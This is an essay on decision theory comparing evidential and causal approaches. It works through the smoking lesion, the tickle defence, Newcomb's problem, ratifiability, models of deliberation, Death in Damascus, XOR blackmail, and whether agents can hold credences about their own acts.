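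Since the hunter will destroy every smoke-lover, a smoke-lover would do best to smoke. But a causal smoke-lover thinks it has only a 50% chance of being one, so it values smoking at 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · (−90) = −40 and abstains. An evidentialist smoke-lover notices that the other robots would have no reason to smoke, so if it smokes, it is almost certainly a smoke-lover. It therefore values smoking at about +10 and smokes.

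Evidentialist robots have an advantage in only one of two stable patterns of behavior. An evidentialist robot values smoking above abstaining only if more than 90% of smokers are smoke-lovers, which requires smoke-lovers to smoke more than nine times as often as the others. If all the robots begin by smoking only at random, smoking is no evidence about their type, so it is worth −40 on evidential theory too, and the smoke-lovers keep abstaining.

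Another commenter defends the causal theorist's choice with a different story that has the same payoffs. A kingdom contains good and evil people who can't tell which they are. A magic sword leads a good person to heroic deeds but gives an evil person a lifelong itch. Someone who thinks she is probably evil should leave the sword alone, even if she is in fact good. A real person might feel a warm glow at the thought of wielding the sword and conclude that she is good, but the commenter points out that the problem doesn't include this information.

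I find this convincing for someone whose only evidence about herself is the share of good people in the kingdom. With these payoffs, she should take the sword only if she is more than 90% confident that she is good. But if good and evil people decide differently, her decision is further evidence about which she is, and under causal theory she ignores that evidence. Ignoring it did no harm in Demski's original case, because smoking was better for a smoke-lover by 10 whether or not the hunter was coming. With the sword, the better option depends on whether she is good or evil.

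Demski tried to handle both cases with a single rule. The agent updates on having chosen an act, then calculates how much better that act is than the alternative under the updated beliefs. He calls this difference the act's "gain". In his original case, the gain from smoking is +10 for a smoke-lover and the gain from abstaining is −10, so the agent smokes. But the rule fails in the counter-case, where the gain from smoking is +10 and the gain from abstaining is 90 − 100 · P(smoke-lover | abstain). Since at most half of the abstainers are smoke-lovers, the gain from abstaining is at least 40, so the agent abstains. When the commenter pointed this out, Demski accepted the correction. *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* defends a similar approach, in which the agent considers news about how much an act would improve things but ignores news about how good things already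 are.

### Reading a craving correctly four times in five

People are somewhere between the self-aware smoker and the robots. They have some access to their own tastes, but they make mistakes.

Suppose the smoker reads her craving correctly 80% of the time, and her mistakes have nothing to do with the gene or with whether she smokes. She looks inward and concludes that she has the craving. In the original population of 1,000, 500 people would reach this conclusion:

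| Reads the craving as present | People | Really have it | Get cancer | Cancer risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes | 330 | 320 | 264 | 80% |
| Abstains | 170 | 80 | 82 | 48% |

Smoking is still evidence of cancer because it is evidence that she read her craving correctly. Of the people who read the craving as present and then smoke, 97% really have it. Of those who read it as present and then abstain, more than half do not have it. With the same values as before, evidential theory values smoking at 10 − 80 = −70 and abstaining at −48, so it recommends abstaining. Causal theory puts her risk of cancer at 69% whether or not she smokes, so it recommends smoking.

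Introspection has narrowed the gap in risk between smokers and abstainers from 45 points to 32, but the gap has to fall below 10 before smoking becomes the better option on evidential theory. She would need to read her craving correctly about 96% of the time to get it that low. If the disutility of cancer were 1,000 instead of 100, she would need to be right about 99.6% of the time, because even a tiny difference in risk would outweigh the pleasure.

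This is a serious limitation of the tickle defence. Whether people know their tastes well enough is an empirical question, and experiments on self-knowledge bear on it, but "well enough" depends on the stakes as well as on the person. Someone could know herself well enough to ignore her choice as evidence of a mild allergy, but not well enough to ignore it as evidence of cancer.

### Would an evidentialist want to look?

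If poor self-knowledge is the problem, the obvious remedy is more self-knowledge. Suppose the smoker follows evidential theory and hasn't noticed whether she has the craving, but a free and perfectly accurate test would tell her.

Whatever the test shows, she will smoke, because smoking is better by 10 once she knows whether she has the craving. Assuming that anyone who smokes gets the pleasure, she will value smoking at −72 if she has the craving and −8 if she doesn't. If deciding to take the test is no evidence about the craving, taking it is worth the average of these, −40, whereas abstaining without taking it is worth −30. So according to evidential theory, she should refuse the test.

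Taking the test may look even worse than that, because she knows it will lead her to smoke. If she regards it as just as bad a sign as smoking, it is worth −65. A smoke-loving robot has a similar problem if someone offers to show it its own utility function. Given its payoffs, it would then smoke no matter what it saw, while the other robots would gain nothing by looking. Looking would therefore become evidence of being a smoke-lover, just as smoking is, until it was worth no more than abstaining.

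In *Evidence and Rationalization*, Wells discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a clear box containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor, who is right 60% of the time, forecast that the agent would take it alone. The agent can also look inside the opaque box before choosing. An evidentialist who looks will take both boxes whatever he sees, so looking is a sign that the opaque box is probably empty. Wells calculates an expected value of $401,000 for looking and $600,000 for taking the opaque box without looking, so the evidentialist declines to look even though looking is free.

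Turning down free evidence seems irrational, but an agent's refusal to look can't by itself settle the dispute between evidential and causal theory. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that it is always rational to gather more evidence before a decision if the evidence is free or nearly free. His result doesn't hold for evidential theory, however, and Wells notes that Patrick Maher showed in 1990 that it sometimes fails for causal theory too.

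The smoker avoids the test to control what she will do later, not to avoid knowledge for its own sake. If something forced her to abstain afterwards, she would be willing to take the test, because testing and then abstaining would still be worth −30. Looking isn't always a bad sign for an evidentialist. One of Demski's commenters imagined an agent that can run a useful calculation before attempting a risky mission, and worried that an evidentialist would skip the calculation and attempt the mission anyway, treating the attempt as a sign that the calculation had come out well. As a reply pointed out, the agent knows enough about itself to avoid this mistake, because it knows it hasn't run the calculation yet and so attempting the mission can't be a sign of the result.

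*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) describes an agent who has no later choice to control. John's captors have tossed a fair coin, and they will torture him if it landed tails. He goes through two rounds in a cell. In each, a light flashes red with probability 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads, and otherwise flashes green. When he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure any later light is red too. His captors then erase his memory, and he is certain he makes the same decision every time he sees red.

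John sees a red light. If he doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that he faces torture. If he does pay, he is the sort of person who rigs the light, so he may have already rigged this one, which makes it weaker evidence. In a version designed to avoid disputes about memory loss, Isaacs and Levinstein calculate that his credence in torture falls to about 87%. If torture is bad enough, an evidentialist will pay for this reduction, even though people who pay face torture just as often as people who don't. Isaacs and Levinstein compare him to someone who pays a company to send her false migraine warnings so that each warning will be less worrying.

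They argue that the tickle defence can't help John because his choice matters, not any feeling before it. I think this is slightly too quick, since he would learn nothing new from paying if he was already sure he would pay. But then, like the highly self-aware smoker, he would have no real decision left to make. They also concede that John might not pay under a rule of ratifiability, which accepts an option only if it still looks best to an agent who assumes she will choose it. They are sceptical of such rules because in some problems no option passes.

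Wells thinks that evidential theory also gives agents too much control over what it requires of them. In his case, $100 is in box A or box B, and Sue can look at a red switch or a green switch before taking a box. A predictor has forecast her choice, placed the money by tossing a fair coin, and set the switches based on both the forecast and the toss. If Sue sees that the red switch is on, the money is certain to be in A if she takes A, but has only a 2/3 probability of being in B if she takes B. If the red switch is off, the probabilities are 1/3 for A and 0 for B. Either way, evidential theory requires her to take A. The green switch works the other way round, so if she looks at that one, the theory requires her to take B. Evidential theory permits her to look at either switch, so she can decide in advance which box it will require her to take.

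Sue's switches and John's lights are outside them, and neither paper is about agents who examine their own tastes, but the smoker's refusal shows that the worry can extend to self-knowledge. Eells needs the agent to know all her beliefs and desires. Yet according to evidential theory, it can be rational for an agent who doesn't know them not to find out. This matters most for attitudes she might discover only by making the effort to think about them, such as not minding a mother's disapproval.

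## Newcomb's problem, where the preferences are known

Demski's robots did badly because they couldn't tell what they wanted, but the participant in Newcomb's problem knows what she wants. She faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and she may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already examined her and forecast her choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that she would take both. She believes that its forecasts are usually right.

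| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right about 90% of the people who take one box and 90% of those who take both. On evidential theory, taking one box is worth 0.9 · $1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 + 0.1 · $1,000,000 = $101,000. On causal theory, taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, because the choice can't change its contents.

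The two theories disagree even if the predictor is mediocre. If R is its accuracy, evidential theory favours one box whenever 1,000,000 · R is greater than 1,000 + 1,000,000 · (1 − R), that is, whenever R is above 0.5005. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the accuracy were only 60%. Neal thinks many people would still take one, and anyone who follows evidential theory should.

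### When everyone wants the same thing

The smoker could learn about her gene from her craving because some people crave cigarettes and others don't. In Newcomb's problem, everyone wants more money and knows the rules.

Suppose there are 1,000 participants, half from a school that teaches causal decision theory and half from a school that teaches evidential theory. In each half, 90% choose as their teachers would. The predictor looks up each participant's school and fills the box for everyone from the evidential school. Of the 500 people who take one box, 450 find the million, compared with 50 of the 500 who take both.

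Suppose a participant introspects and confirms that she wants money. All 1,000 people want money, so this preference doesn't explain why they choose differently. The figures stay at 90% and 10%, and her choice is as informative as before. A fact about how she reasons would be more useful. If she remembers that she went to the causal school, and knows how the predictor works, she knows that the opaque box is empty whatever she does.

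Besides knowledge of one's tastes, the tickle defence therefore requires Eells's assumption that a common cause affects a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires, and not by changing her decision rule. On this assumption, two rational people who choose differently must differ in their beliefs or desires, and each can in principle know her own.

Neal replies that this works only if everyone involved has made no mistakes about decision theory, which takes more than trying to reason well. Yet people have argued over Newcomb's problem for fifty-seven years, and whichever side is right, many careful thinkers have been wrong for decades. Perfectly rational participants would also all choose alike, so the predictor would need no skill.

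A common cause could act through the decision theory a person uses. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends evidential theory, called this idea absurd in the smoking case. A lesion that makes people smoke would do so even if they had never heard of any link between smoking and cancer. Those people should make the same choice under either evidential or causal theory, so the lesion can't work by making them follow one theory rather than the other.

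Neal answers with a story in which there are no such people. Everyone wants to smoke, and everyone once believed, wrongly, that smoking was correlated with cancer but didn't cause it. Some people smoked anyway and others abstained. Later research found a real correlation, but a trial that randomly assigned people to smoke or abstain found no effect on cancer. Interviews found no difference in beliefs or desires between smokers and abstainers. The only remaining explanation is that the lesion affects the rule people use to decide.

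Neal admits this story is rather implausible. Ahmed seems right about any realistic lesion, but Newcomb's predictor doesn't need a lesion. A philosophy course can easily change someone's views on decision theory without changing how much she likes money.

### A predictor who uses statistics

Neal's realistic scenarios depend on mundane causes of this kind. The predictor sorts participants into categories by birthplace, height, brain size, whether they have taken a philosophy course, and the like. It then needs to know how often people in each category take one box. Asking them would be unreliable, because people often don't do what they say they would. So the predictor first runs trials on people it has tricked into believing that its forecasts are already accurate, and adjusts the accuracy it claims until it can achieve that accuracy.

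The predictor also has to randomise to be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. Suppose 80% of the population are in a category where 5% take one box, and the other 20% are in a category where 55% do. If the predictor always predicts each category's more common choice, it will be right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If it predicts one box for everyone in the second category and for a random 14% of the first, it will be right about 77% of each group.

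Whether the choice is informative depends on what the participants know. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes. She can therefore work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses, so her choice gives her no further information. In other cases the contestant knows less. The figures below are for a predictor with two categories and an accuracy of 70%.

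| What the participant knows | Her credence that the forecast matches her choice |
|---|---|
| Her category and how often the predictor forecasts one box for it | Varies, but her choice tells her nothing about the box |
| All the predictor's statistics, but not her own category | 70% |
| Her category, but not how people in either category choose (equal categories) | 70% |
| The same, in a category with 80% of the population | 72% |
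| The same, in a category with 20% of the population | 63% |

Participants also know many things about themselves that the predictor doesn't, such as the religion they were raised in or a headache that came on while they were thinking. Neal regards this private knowledge as the biggest threat to his scenarios, since someone with an unusual trait may doubt that the predictor's record applies to her. In one of his calculations, a participant with a trait that only 20% of people share is 56% confident that the forecast matches her choice.

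In Neal's most lopsided example, a participant starts out expecting most people in both categories to take both boxes. She ends up 77% confident of finding the million if she takes one box and 71% if she takes both. Neal wouldn't count this as a proper Newcomb problem, because the predictor's stated accuracy no longer applies to her. But evidential theory still favours taking one box by about $55,000. With these payoffs, it would recommend both boxes only if her self-knowledge shrank the gap between the two probabilities to less than a tenth of a percentage point.

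### Both boxes, or one?

Neal recommends taking both boxes in all of these scenarios. To persuade people who disagree, he starts with an "impersonal" version, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. It fills every opaque box if most people take one box, and otherwise leaves them all empty. A participant knows that either 80% or 20% of people take one box, but not which. If she sees herself as typical and thinks the two equally likely beforehand, taking one box should make her 80% confident that the million is there. Yet everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers, and the objection that one-boxers end up richer doesn't apply.

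According to Neal, the standard problem differs mainly in having more tangled causes. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. The two groups differ in religion, diet, ancestry and reading, and perhaps in how they think about puzzles with boxes. The predictor might be using church membership lists or bowling scores. A participant couldn't trace all the influences that connect her choice with the choices in the predictor's data. But Neal thinks she should still take both boxes, because she would do better by taking both if she knew the influences, whatever they were.

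Ahmed rejects this last step. Before the participant learns about the influences, her choice is a symptom of what is in the box, and afterwards it isn't. He thinks she faces a different problem in each case, and that assuming both must have the same answer begs the question against evidential theory. His reply seems fair. In the standard problem, unlike the impersonal one, people who take one box tend to leave richer, and someone who thinks that is a good reason to do so can consistently reject the argument. The argument is stronger against someone who would smoke in the story about decision rules. She has no craving to serve as evidence of the lesion before she chooses, so she must be ignoring what her choice reveals about it. It is then hard to see why she should consider what her choice reveals about her schooling.

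Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, argue that a person should smoke but take one box. They think a predictor differs from a lesion because it builds an accurate model of how the agent reasons. They compare the agent and the model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Someone who sees one add 6,288 to 1,048 and get 7,336 can be fairly sure the other would give the same answer to the same sum. They conclude that an agent should ask what would happen if her method of deciding produced a different answer both in her own head and in the model. They also point out that a causal theorist would gladly bind herself to take one box before the prediction if she could, but would see no benefit in binding herself not to smoke.

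This argument is less persuasive for a predictor that knows only the participant's bowling scores and church, because it has no model of her reasoning. The argument is much more persuasive for the other kind of predictor Neal considers, which simulates her thoughts in detail. He doubts that any other kind could be, say, 99.99% accurate, because a decision may depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind or a pencil breaks.

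Neal assumes a functionalist view of the mind, on which a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person would be conscious. A participant then can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real person's box. Suppose she gives each possibility a credence of 50% and wants the real person to do well either way. On causal theory, taking one box is better by:

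0.5 · $1,000,000 − 0.5 · $1,000 = $499,500

Causal theory therefore recommends taking one box, because the participant may be the simulation whose choice determines what goes into it. The usual disagreement would return if, as a simulation, she wouldn't care about the real person. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre, because she is never sure that she isn't the real person.

### Judging a decision as if it were already made

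Some evidential theorists want to take both boxes in the ordinary version, and Richard Jeffrey proposed a way for them to do so. As Khan explains it, an agent should maximise news value as she expects to see it once she has made her decision, rather than as she sees it now. A decision is *ratifiable* if, supposing she has made it, no other act looks better.

Suppose the predictor is 90% accurate and the participant has decided to take one box. Given that decision, there is a 90% chance that the million is there. If the decision carries all the evidence about the forecast, the chance stays at 90% even if she takes both boxes at the last moment. Taking one box is then worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $901,000, so the decision to take one isn't ratifiable. If she has instead decided to take both, the chance of the million is 10%, so taking one box is worth $100,000 and taking both is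 worth $101,000. Taking both boxes is therefore the only ratifiable option.

As with the smoker who knew her final preference, the result depends on what a last-minute slip would be evidence of. If the predictor forecasts what people actually do, slips included, then taking the second box by mistake would be a sign that the opaque box was empty, even after deciding to take only the opaque box. An agent facing such a predictor could ratify a decision to take one box.

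### Deliberation, step by step

Ratifiability is a test of finished decisions and does not specify how an agent reaches one. In the 1980s, the philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process in which the agent keeps learning from her own inclinations. Huttegger describes the model in detail.

Let p be the agent's credence that she will take both boxes, assuming a deliberating agent can have such credences. If p is high, the opaque box is probably empty. She uses this evidence to compare the two options, and becomes more confident that she will take whichever looks better. Her new credence is also evidence about the box, so she compares the options again. In Skyrms's model, p rises whenever taking both boxes has the higher evidential value, and falls whenever taking only the opaque box does.

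The outcome depends on the gap between the probability of the million if she takes one box and its probability if she takes both. If the gap stays at 80 percentage points throughout, taking one box always looks better, and she becomes certain that she will do so. But on the tickle defence, her act should become less informative as she learns about her own attitudes. Skyrms represented this by letting the gap shrink to zero as p approaches 0 or 1, where she is nearly sure what she will do.

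For example, suppose the gap is 3.2 · p · (1 − p), which is 80 points when p is 50%. An agent who starts there finds one box much more attractive, so p falls. The gap narrows as she becomes surer of herself, but she still prefers one box until the gap is only 0.1 points, when p is about 0.03%. If p fell any further, the extra $1,000 would outweigh the remaining evidence, and p would rise again. She therefore ends up about 99.97% sure that she will take one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". An agent becomes certain of taking both only if she starts out more than 99.97% sure that she will.

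Eells responded that people also feel some urgency to decide, which pushes them out of indecision late in their deliberation. Huttegger objects that whether someone rushes or procrastinates isn't part of the preferences that evidential theory works with, so Eells was really proposing a new decision theory.

Huttegger changes a different part of Skyrms's model. He lets the gap shrink as the agent learns about her own inclinations, whether or not she is getting closer to a decision. He also assumes that the gap stays closed once it has closed. These figures show how one such deliberation might go.

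| Stage | P(million given one box) | P(million given both) | Value of one box | Value of both | She leans towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 10% | $900,000 | $101,000 | One box |
| Later | 60% | 40% | $600,000 | $401,000 | One box |
| Nearly done | 50.04% | 49.96% | $500,400 | $500,600 | Both |
| End | 50% | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | Both |

At first, the agent becomes more confident that she will take one box, as in Skyrms's model. But the gap keeps closing even if she is still undecided. Once it is less than 0.1 points, taking both boxes looks better, and from then on she becomes steadily more confident that she will take both. In Huttegger's model, this happens from almost any starting point.

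The final probability of 50% comes from the simplifying assumption that the two probabilities always add up to 100%. Without that assumption she still takes both boxes, but her final probability of getting the million may be higher or lower than 50%, depending on how her deliberation went.

The argument depends almost entirely on the gap closing. Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 once the choice stops being evidence, so any process that fully closes the gap will lead to both boxes. It is much less clear that reflection would close it. Huttegger accepts that evidential and causal theory can still conflict, but only when an agent expects not to be fully effective. For example, she might believe that the predictor knows more than she does about how she makes decisions. Participants in the town of Norwegians and Italians are in this position. They could deliberate for a week without finding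 out how their upbringing affects their choice, and with a million dollars at stake, even a small remaining gap would matter.

### Death in Damascus

Even if reflection closes the gap, evidential and causal theory may still disagree. Khan shows this using Death in Damascus, a problem Gibbard and Harper introduced to decision theory. Tereza meets Death in Damascus, and he tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already written down where he will be, based on a reliable prediction of where she will go, and she will die if they are in the same city. Surviving is worth 10 to her, and fleeing is worth −1.

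| | Death waits in Damascus | Death waits in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Tereza stays | 0 | 10 |
| Tereza flees | 9 | −1 |

If Death is right 99% of the time, staying is worth 0.1 and fleeing −0.9 under evidential theory, so Tereza should stay and save the fare. If she follows causal theory instead, becoming confident that she will stay should make her expect Death in Damascus, so fleeing looks better, but as she becomes confident that she will flee, staying looks better. Some causal theorists recommend fleeing with whatever probability would make the two options equally good. Khan gives this probability as 0.474, but with these payoffs and 99% reliability it is about 0.449.

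Now suppose that Tereza follows evidential theory and deliberates as in Huttegger's model. Let a be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and b the probability that he is there given that she flees. The values of her options are:

V(stay) = 10a

V(flee) = 9(1 − b) − b = 9 − 10b

Staying is better if a + b is more than 0.9, and fleeing is better if it is less. In Newcomb's problem, the advice depends on the difference between the two probabilities, so it has to change as the difference shrinks to zero. Here it depends on their sum, which can be above or below 0.9 even when the two probabilities are equal.

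Suppose Tereza begins with a at 1% and b at 99%. Three ways of closing the gap give these results:

| How her self-knowledge changes the probabilities | Final probability that Death is in Aleppo | Value of staying | Value of fleeing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both move to their average | 50% | 5 | 4 | She stays |
| b falls to match a | 1% | 0.1 | 8.9 | She flees |
| a rises to match b | 99% | 9.9 | −0.9 | She stays |

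Khan thinks moving to the average is the most plausible, because both probabilities reflect how reliable Death is and neither deserves more trust. But then the sum never changes, so Tereza's final probabilities depend on her initial ones. If Death were worse at predicting people who flee, she might begin with b at only 75%. She would then conclude that Death had a 38% chance of being in Aleppo, so staying would be worth 3.8 and fleeing 5.2, and she would flee.

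For Tereza to reach the causal theorist's mixed answer, her beliefs about her choice and about Death would have to change at exactly the right relative speeds, which Khan considers contrived. The same difficulty arises in Sobel's popcorn story, where neither option is dominant. Once Tereza's choice is no longer evidence of where Death is, she still needs a view about where he is, and her self-knowledge doesn't provide one.

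### A letter about termites

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the tickle defence and ratifiability can lead an evidential theorist to smoke, but they hold that evidential theory fails in problems where neither helps. One such problem is XOR blackmail ("XOR" means "exclusive or"). A woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who never lies or makes mistakes finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether she would pay $1,000 if she received a certain letter. According to the letter, either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. The predictor sends the letter only if this is correct, and she receives it.

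Paying won't get rid of any termites, so under causal theory she should refuse. But given the letter, paying means she has no termites, and refusing means she does. Under evidential theory, the value of paying is therefore −$1,000 and the value of refusing is −$1,000,000, so she should pay.

An example with 1,000 homeowners shows why self-knowledge doesn't help. They all have the same tastes, beliefs and way of reasoning, and they know these perfectly. Whether they would pay depends on passing moods that only the predictor can foresee. Termites have infested 100 of the houses. Half of the owners with termites would pay, as would half of those without.

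| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay | 450 owners, who get the letter | 50 owners, who don't |
| Would refuse | 450 owners, who don't get the letter | 50 owners, who do |

In the whole group, 10% of both those who would pay and those who would refuse have termites. No common cause connects the choice with the termites. But among the 500 who receive the letter, none of the payers have termites and all of the refusers do. This correlation appears among the recipients because the letter is a common *effect* of the forecast and the state of the house. The tickle defence works by finding the mental state through which a common cause acts, and there is no such state in this case.

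A woman who knew herself even better might be certain that she was going to pay. She would then know as soon as she opened the letter that her house was sound, so paying would tell her nothing new. But she would still have to accept that if the letter is true and she refuses, she has termites. This is also why ratifiability doesn't help, as long as the predictor forecasts what people actually do and not just what they decide. Whether she has decided to pay or to refuse, paying looks better to her, because it would mean that she had no termites. So paying is ratifiable and refusing isn't.

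Following this advice costs owners money without protecting them from termites. The 500 owners who would pay have termites just as often as the 500 who would refuse, and 450 of them are $1,000 poorer.

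## A bet on one's own decision

In the models of deliberation that Skyrms and Huttegger built, someone can be 60% confident that she will take both boxes while she is still making up her mind. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought this was impossible. He held that deliberation "crowds out" prediction, so someone choosing between two options can't also assign a probability to taking either one. Wolfgang Spohn had defended much the same view in 1977.

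*Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) distinguishes a weak version of the claim from a strong one. The weak version is that a deliberating agent never gives one of her options a probability of 0 or 1. This is fairly easy to accept, since a smoker who is certain that she will smoke has no real decision left to make. The strong version is that a deliberating agent gives her options no probabilities at all. Levi and Spohn defended the strong version, though Levi applied it only to the choice an agent is making now. He allowed that she can predict her own later choices just as she predicts other people's.

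### Ten for A, nine for B

Decision theorists often use bets to measure credences. Someone who is 40% confident that it will rain should pay up to 1.20 for a ticket that pays 3 if it rains, and up to 2.40 for a ticket that pays 6. Her betting rate is the ratio of price to payout, which is 40% in both cases.

Suppose a customer in a café is choosing between two coffees. A is worth 10 to her and B is worth 9. Someone offers her a ticket that pays 3 if she chooses B. If she buys it at price c and chooses B, she ends up with 9 + 3 − c = 12 − c. Without the ticket, she would choose A and get 10. So she will buy the ticket at any price below 2, and then choose B.

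Before the offer, she might have been 95% sure that she would order A. If the ticket were about the weather and she gave it a 5% chance of winning, it would be worth only 0.15 to her. But she should pay up to 2 for this one, whatever she thought beforehand, because she can make sure that it wins. Spohn argued that her willingness to buy depends only on whether her net gain is big enough to put B at the top of her ranking.

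Her betting rate isn't even stable. A ticket on B is worth 1 less to her than it pays, because she has to give up the better coffee to collect. For comparison, suppose someone also offers her a ticket that pays if a blind tasting shows she likes B better. She expects to like A better, but she suspects A's reputation has influenced her, so she is 40% confident that B will win.

| The ticket pays | Highest price if it depends on her choosing B | Betting rate | Highest price if it depends on her liking B better | Betting rate |
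|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0.40 | 40% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.80 | 40% |
| 3 | 2 | 67% | 1.20 | 40% |
| 10 | 9 | 90% | 4.00 | 40% |

Buying the tasting ticket doesn't change how the coffee tastes to her, and she can't rig the result because she doesn't know which cup is which. The price can therefore reflect her credence. This is somewhat idealised, since a bookmaker who offers to bet on her tastes may know something she doesn't. Rabinowicz points out that bets on any event have this problem, and that theorists avoid it by imagining a bookmaker with no hidden motives.

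She is going to order A anyway, so she will pay any price below 3 for a ticket that pays 3 if she does. Her betting rate is 100% for A and 67% for B, although she will order only one of them.

### Must a credence be a betting rate?

Spohn's argument assumes that the customer is certain she will choose B if she buys the ticket. Rabinowicz objects that betting on an act isn't the same as deciding to do it, and she might doubt that one would follow the other. Suppose her credence is q that she will choose B once she has the ticket, and that otherwise she will choose A. Buying the ticket is then worth:

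q · 12 + (1 − q) · 10 − c = 10 + 2q − c

She should pay up to 2q, which is 1.80 if q is 90%. The price now does measure a credence, but it is her credence that she will choose B *if she holds the ticket*, which may be very different from her credence that she would choose B before anyone offered her the ticket. She could be certain of following through only if she were certain that she would act rationally. But then, if she can work out which option is best, she must be certain which one she will take, which contradicts the weak version of the claim.

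The argument doesn't need this certainty. If offering her a ticket makes her much more likely to choose B, the offer changes the probability it was supposed to measure. Rabinowicz replies that this would rule out too much. Someone who bets that she will go to the gym next Tuesday also gains a reason to go, yet Levi wanted to let people predict what they will do next Tuesday. The bet would give her no extra motive if she forgot it until Tuesday had passed, but she has no time to forget a bet that she makes at the same moment as the choice.

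Rabinowicz therefore accepts that an agent has no ordinary betting rate for an act she is deciding on. He concludes that a credence need not correspond to a betting rate, since betting is only one of the things that beliefs guide.

Rabinowicz also proposes an arrangement that might still measure act credences. The customer agrees to a price for the ticket without knowing whether the other party will make her buy it or sell it. If she is 40% confident that she will choose B, a ticket that pays 3 if she does is worth 1.20 to her. At a price of 1.50 she expects to lose 0.30 if she has to buy, and at a price of 1.00 she expects to lose 0.20 if she has to sell. If she judges an arrangement by its worst case, the only price she will accept is 1.20. As long as she has no idea which side of the bet she will be on, the bet gives her no extra reason to choose either coffee. Rabinowicz admits that such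 complete uncertainty is rare.

Levi would probably have rejected the measurement, because he thought that offering someone a bet on her own act gives her more options. She can order A or B, each with or without the ticket. On this view, a customer who is going to order A would accept Rabinowicz's arrangement only at a price of 0, since at any higher price she might have to buy a ticket she knows will lose.

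Levi's main argument is also based on the longer list of options. Given the choice, the customer will order A and buy the ticket on A at any price up to the full payout. If her betting rate is her credence, she must be certain that she will order A. But Levi held that an option someone is certain she won't take isn't open to her. A would then be her only option. The same would happen in every decision, so there would never be an irrational option for a theory of rational choice to rule out.

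Rabinowicz replies that someone may be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A driver stuck behind a slow van may want to pull out and accelerate, but he shouldn't accelerate if he isn't sure he will pull out. Similarly, the customer may be willing to order A and buy a ticket on it at full price, but unwilling to buy the ticket if she has any doubt about ordering A.

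Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that this doubt does not arise in the situation he describes. Ordering A with the ticket is a single option under her control, so if she picks it, it happens. If she has to evaluate the ticket on its own, someone or something else must be determining which coffee she gets. She can then have a reasonable credence that it will be A, but she isn't deliberating.

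Levi seems right that nothing separates the bet from the act when an agent chooses both together. But his argument still needs the premise that her credence is her betting rate, which Rabinowicz denies. Levi says he always meant the argument to depend on this premise. He claims that act credences are a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation if they don't guide her bets, not that an agent who has them is incoherent.

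This makes the betting argument less decisive than it first appears. A runner who bets on herself to win a race may try harder because of the bet, so we can't tell from the price she pays exactly what she thought of her chances, but few people would conclude that she had no opinion about them.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, show where the argument does succeed. In the 1920s Frank Ramsey defined credences by the gambles that an agent would accept. In his system, a gamble on whether the agent will accept a second gamble only adds a reward for accepting or refusing the second one. So a present act has no credence in the system, because no choice could reveal one. Ramsey thought an agent could have a degree of belief in a result given an act without having one in the act, which he said was not "an intellectual problem" for the person deciding. But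 there are other definitions of credence, so this doesn't settle whether people have credences in their present acts.

### What would act credences be for?

Spohn also argued, more simply, that the agent picks the act she likes best, "be its probability as it may", so there is no point in attributing act probabilities to her. The formulas of evidential and causal decision theory partly support him. For example, in Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor, taking one box has the same evidential value whether the participant thought she was 5% or 95% likely to do it.

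The philosopher James Joyce, who defends causal theory, agrees that act credences play no part when an agent calculates expected utilities. As Liu and Price recount, he thinks it is always a fallacy to reason that one should do something because one is likely to do it. But he thinks act credences are needed to explain how deliberation causes action. On his account, an agent becomes more confident that she will decide on A as A comes to look better, and once she is certain, she has decided. Becoming more confident of something because it looks good would be wishful thinking about almost any other subject, but here the belief makes itself true, so she always has evidence for it.

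Rabinowicz suggests more everyday uses for act credences. Someone who is very unlikely to take an unattractive option needn't spend long considering it. Act credences can also explain why some decisions are unstable, as Tereza's is in Death in Damascus. Her credence that she will stay isn't in the formula for expected utility, but it affects her credence about where Death is, which is in the formula.

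An agent might even care about her own predictions. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a rebel, Bob, who does the opposite of whatever anyone predicts. A machine predicts his behaviour with 99% accuracy as long as he doesn't see the result. If he enjoys defying forecasts, it doesn't seem fallacious for him to take them into account, including his own. But if he acts only when he gives the act a probability below 50%, he can't correctly and confidently forecast what he will do. An agent like Bob seems to give Levi some support, although most people aren't trying to surprise themselves.

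A prohibition on act credences would also affect the agent's other beliefs. If E is something that her act A is evidence for or against, the probability calculus implies that:

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not-A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not-A)]

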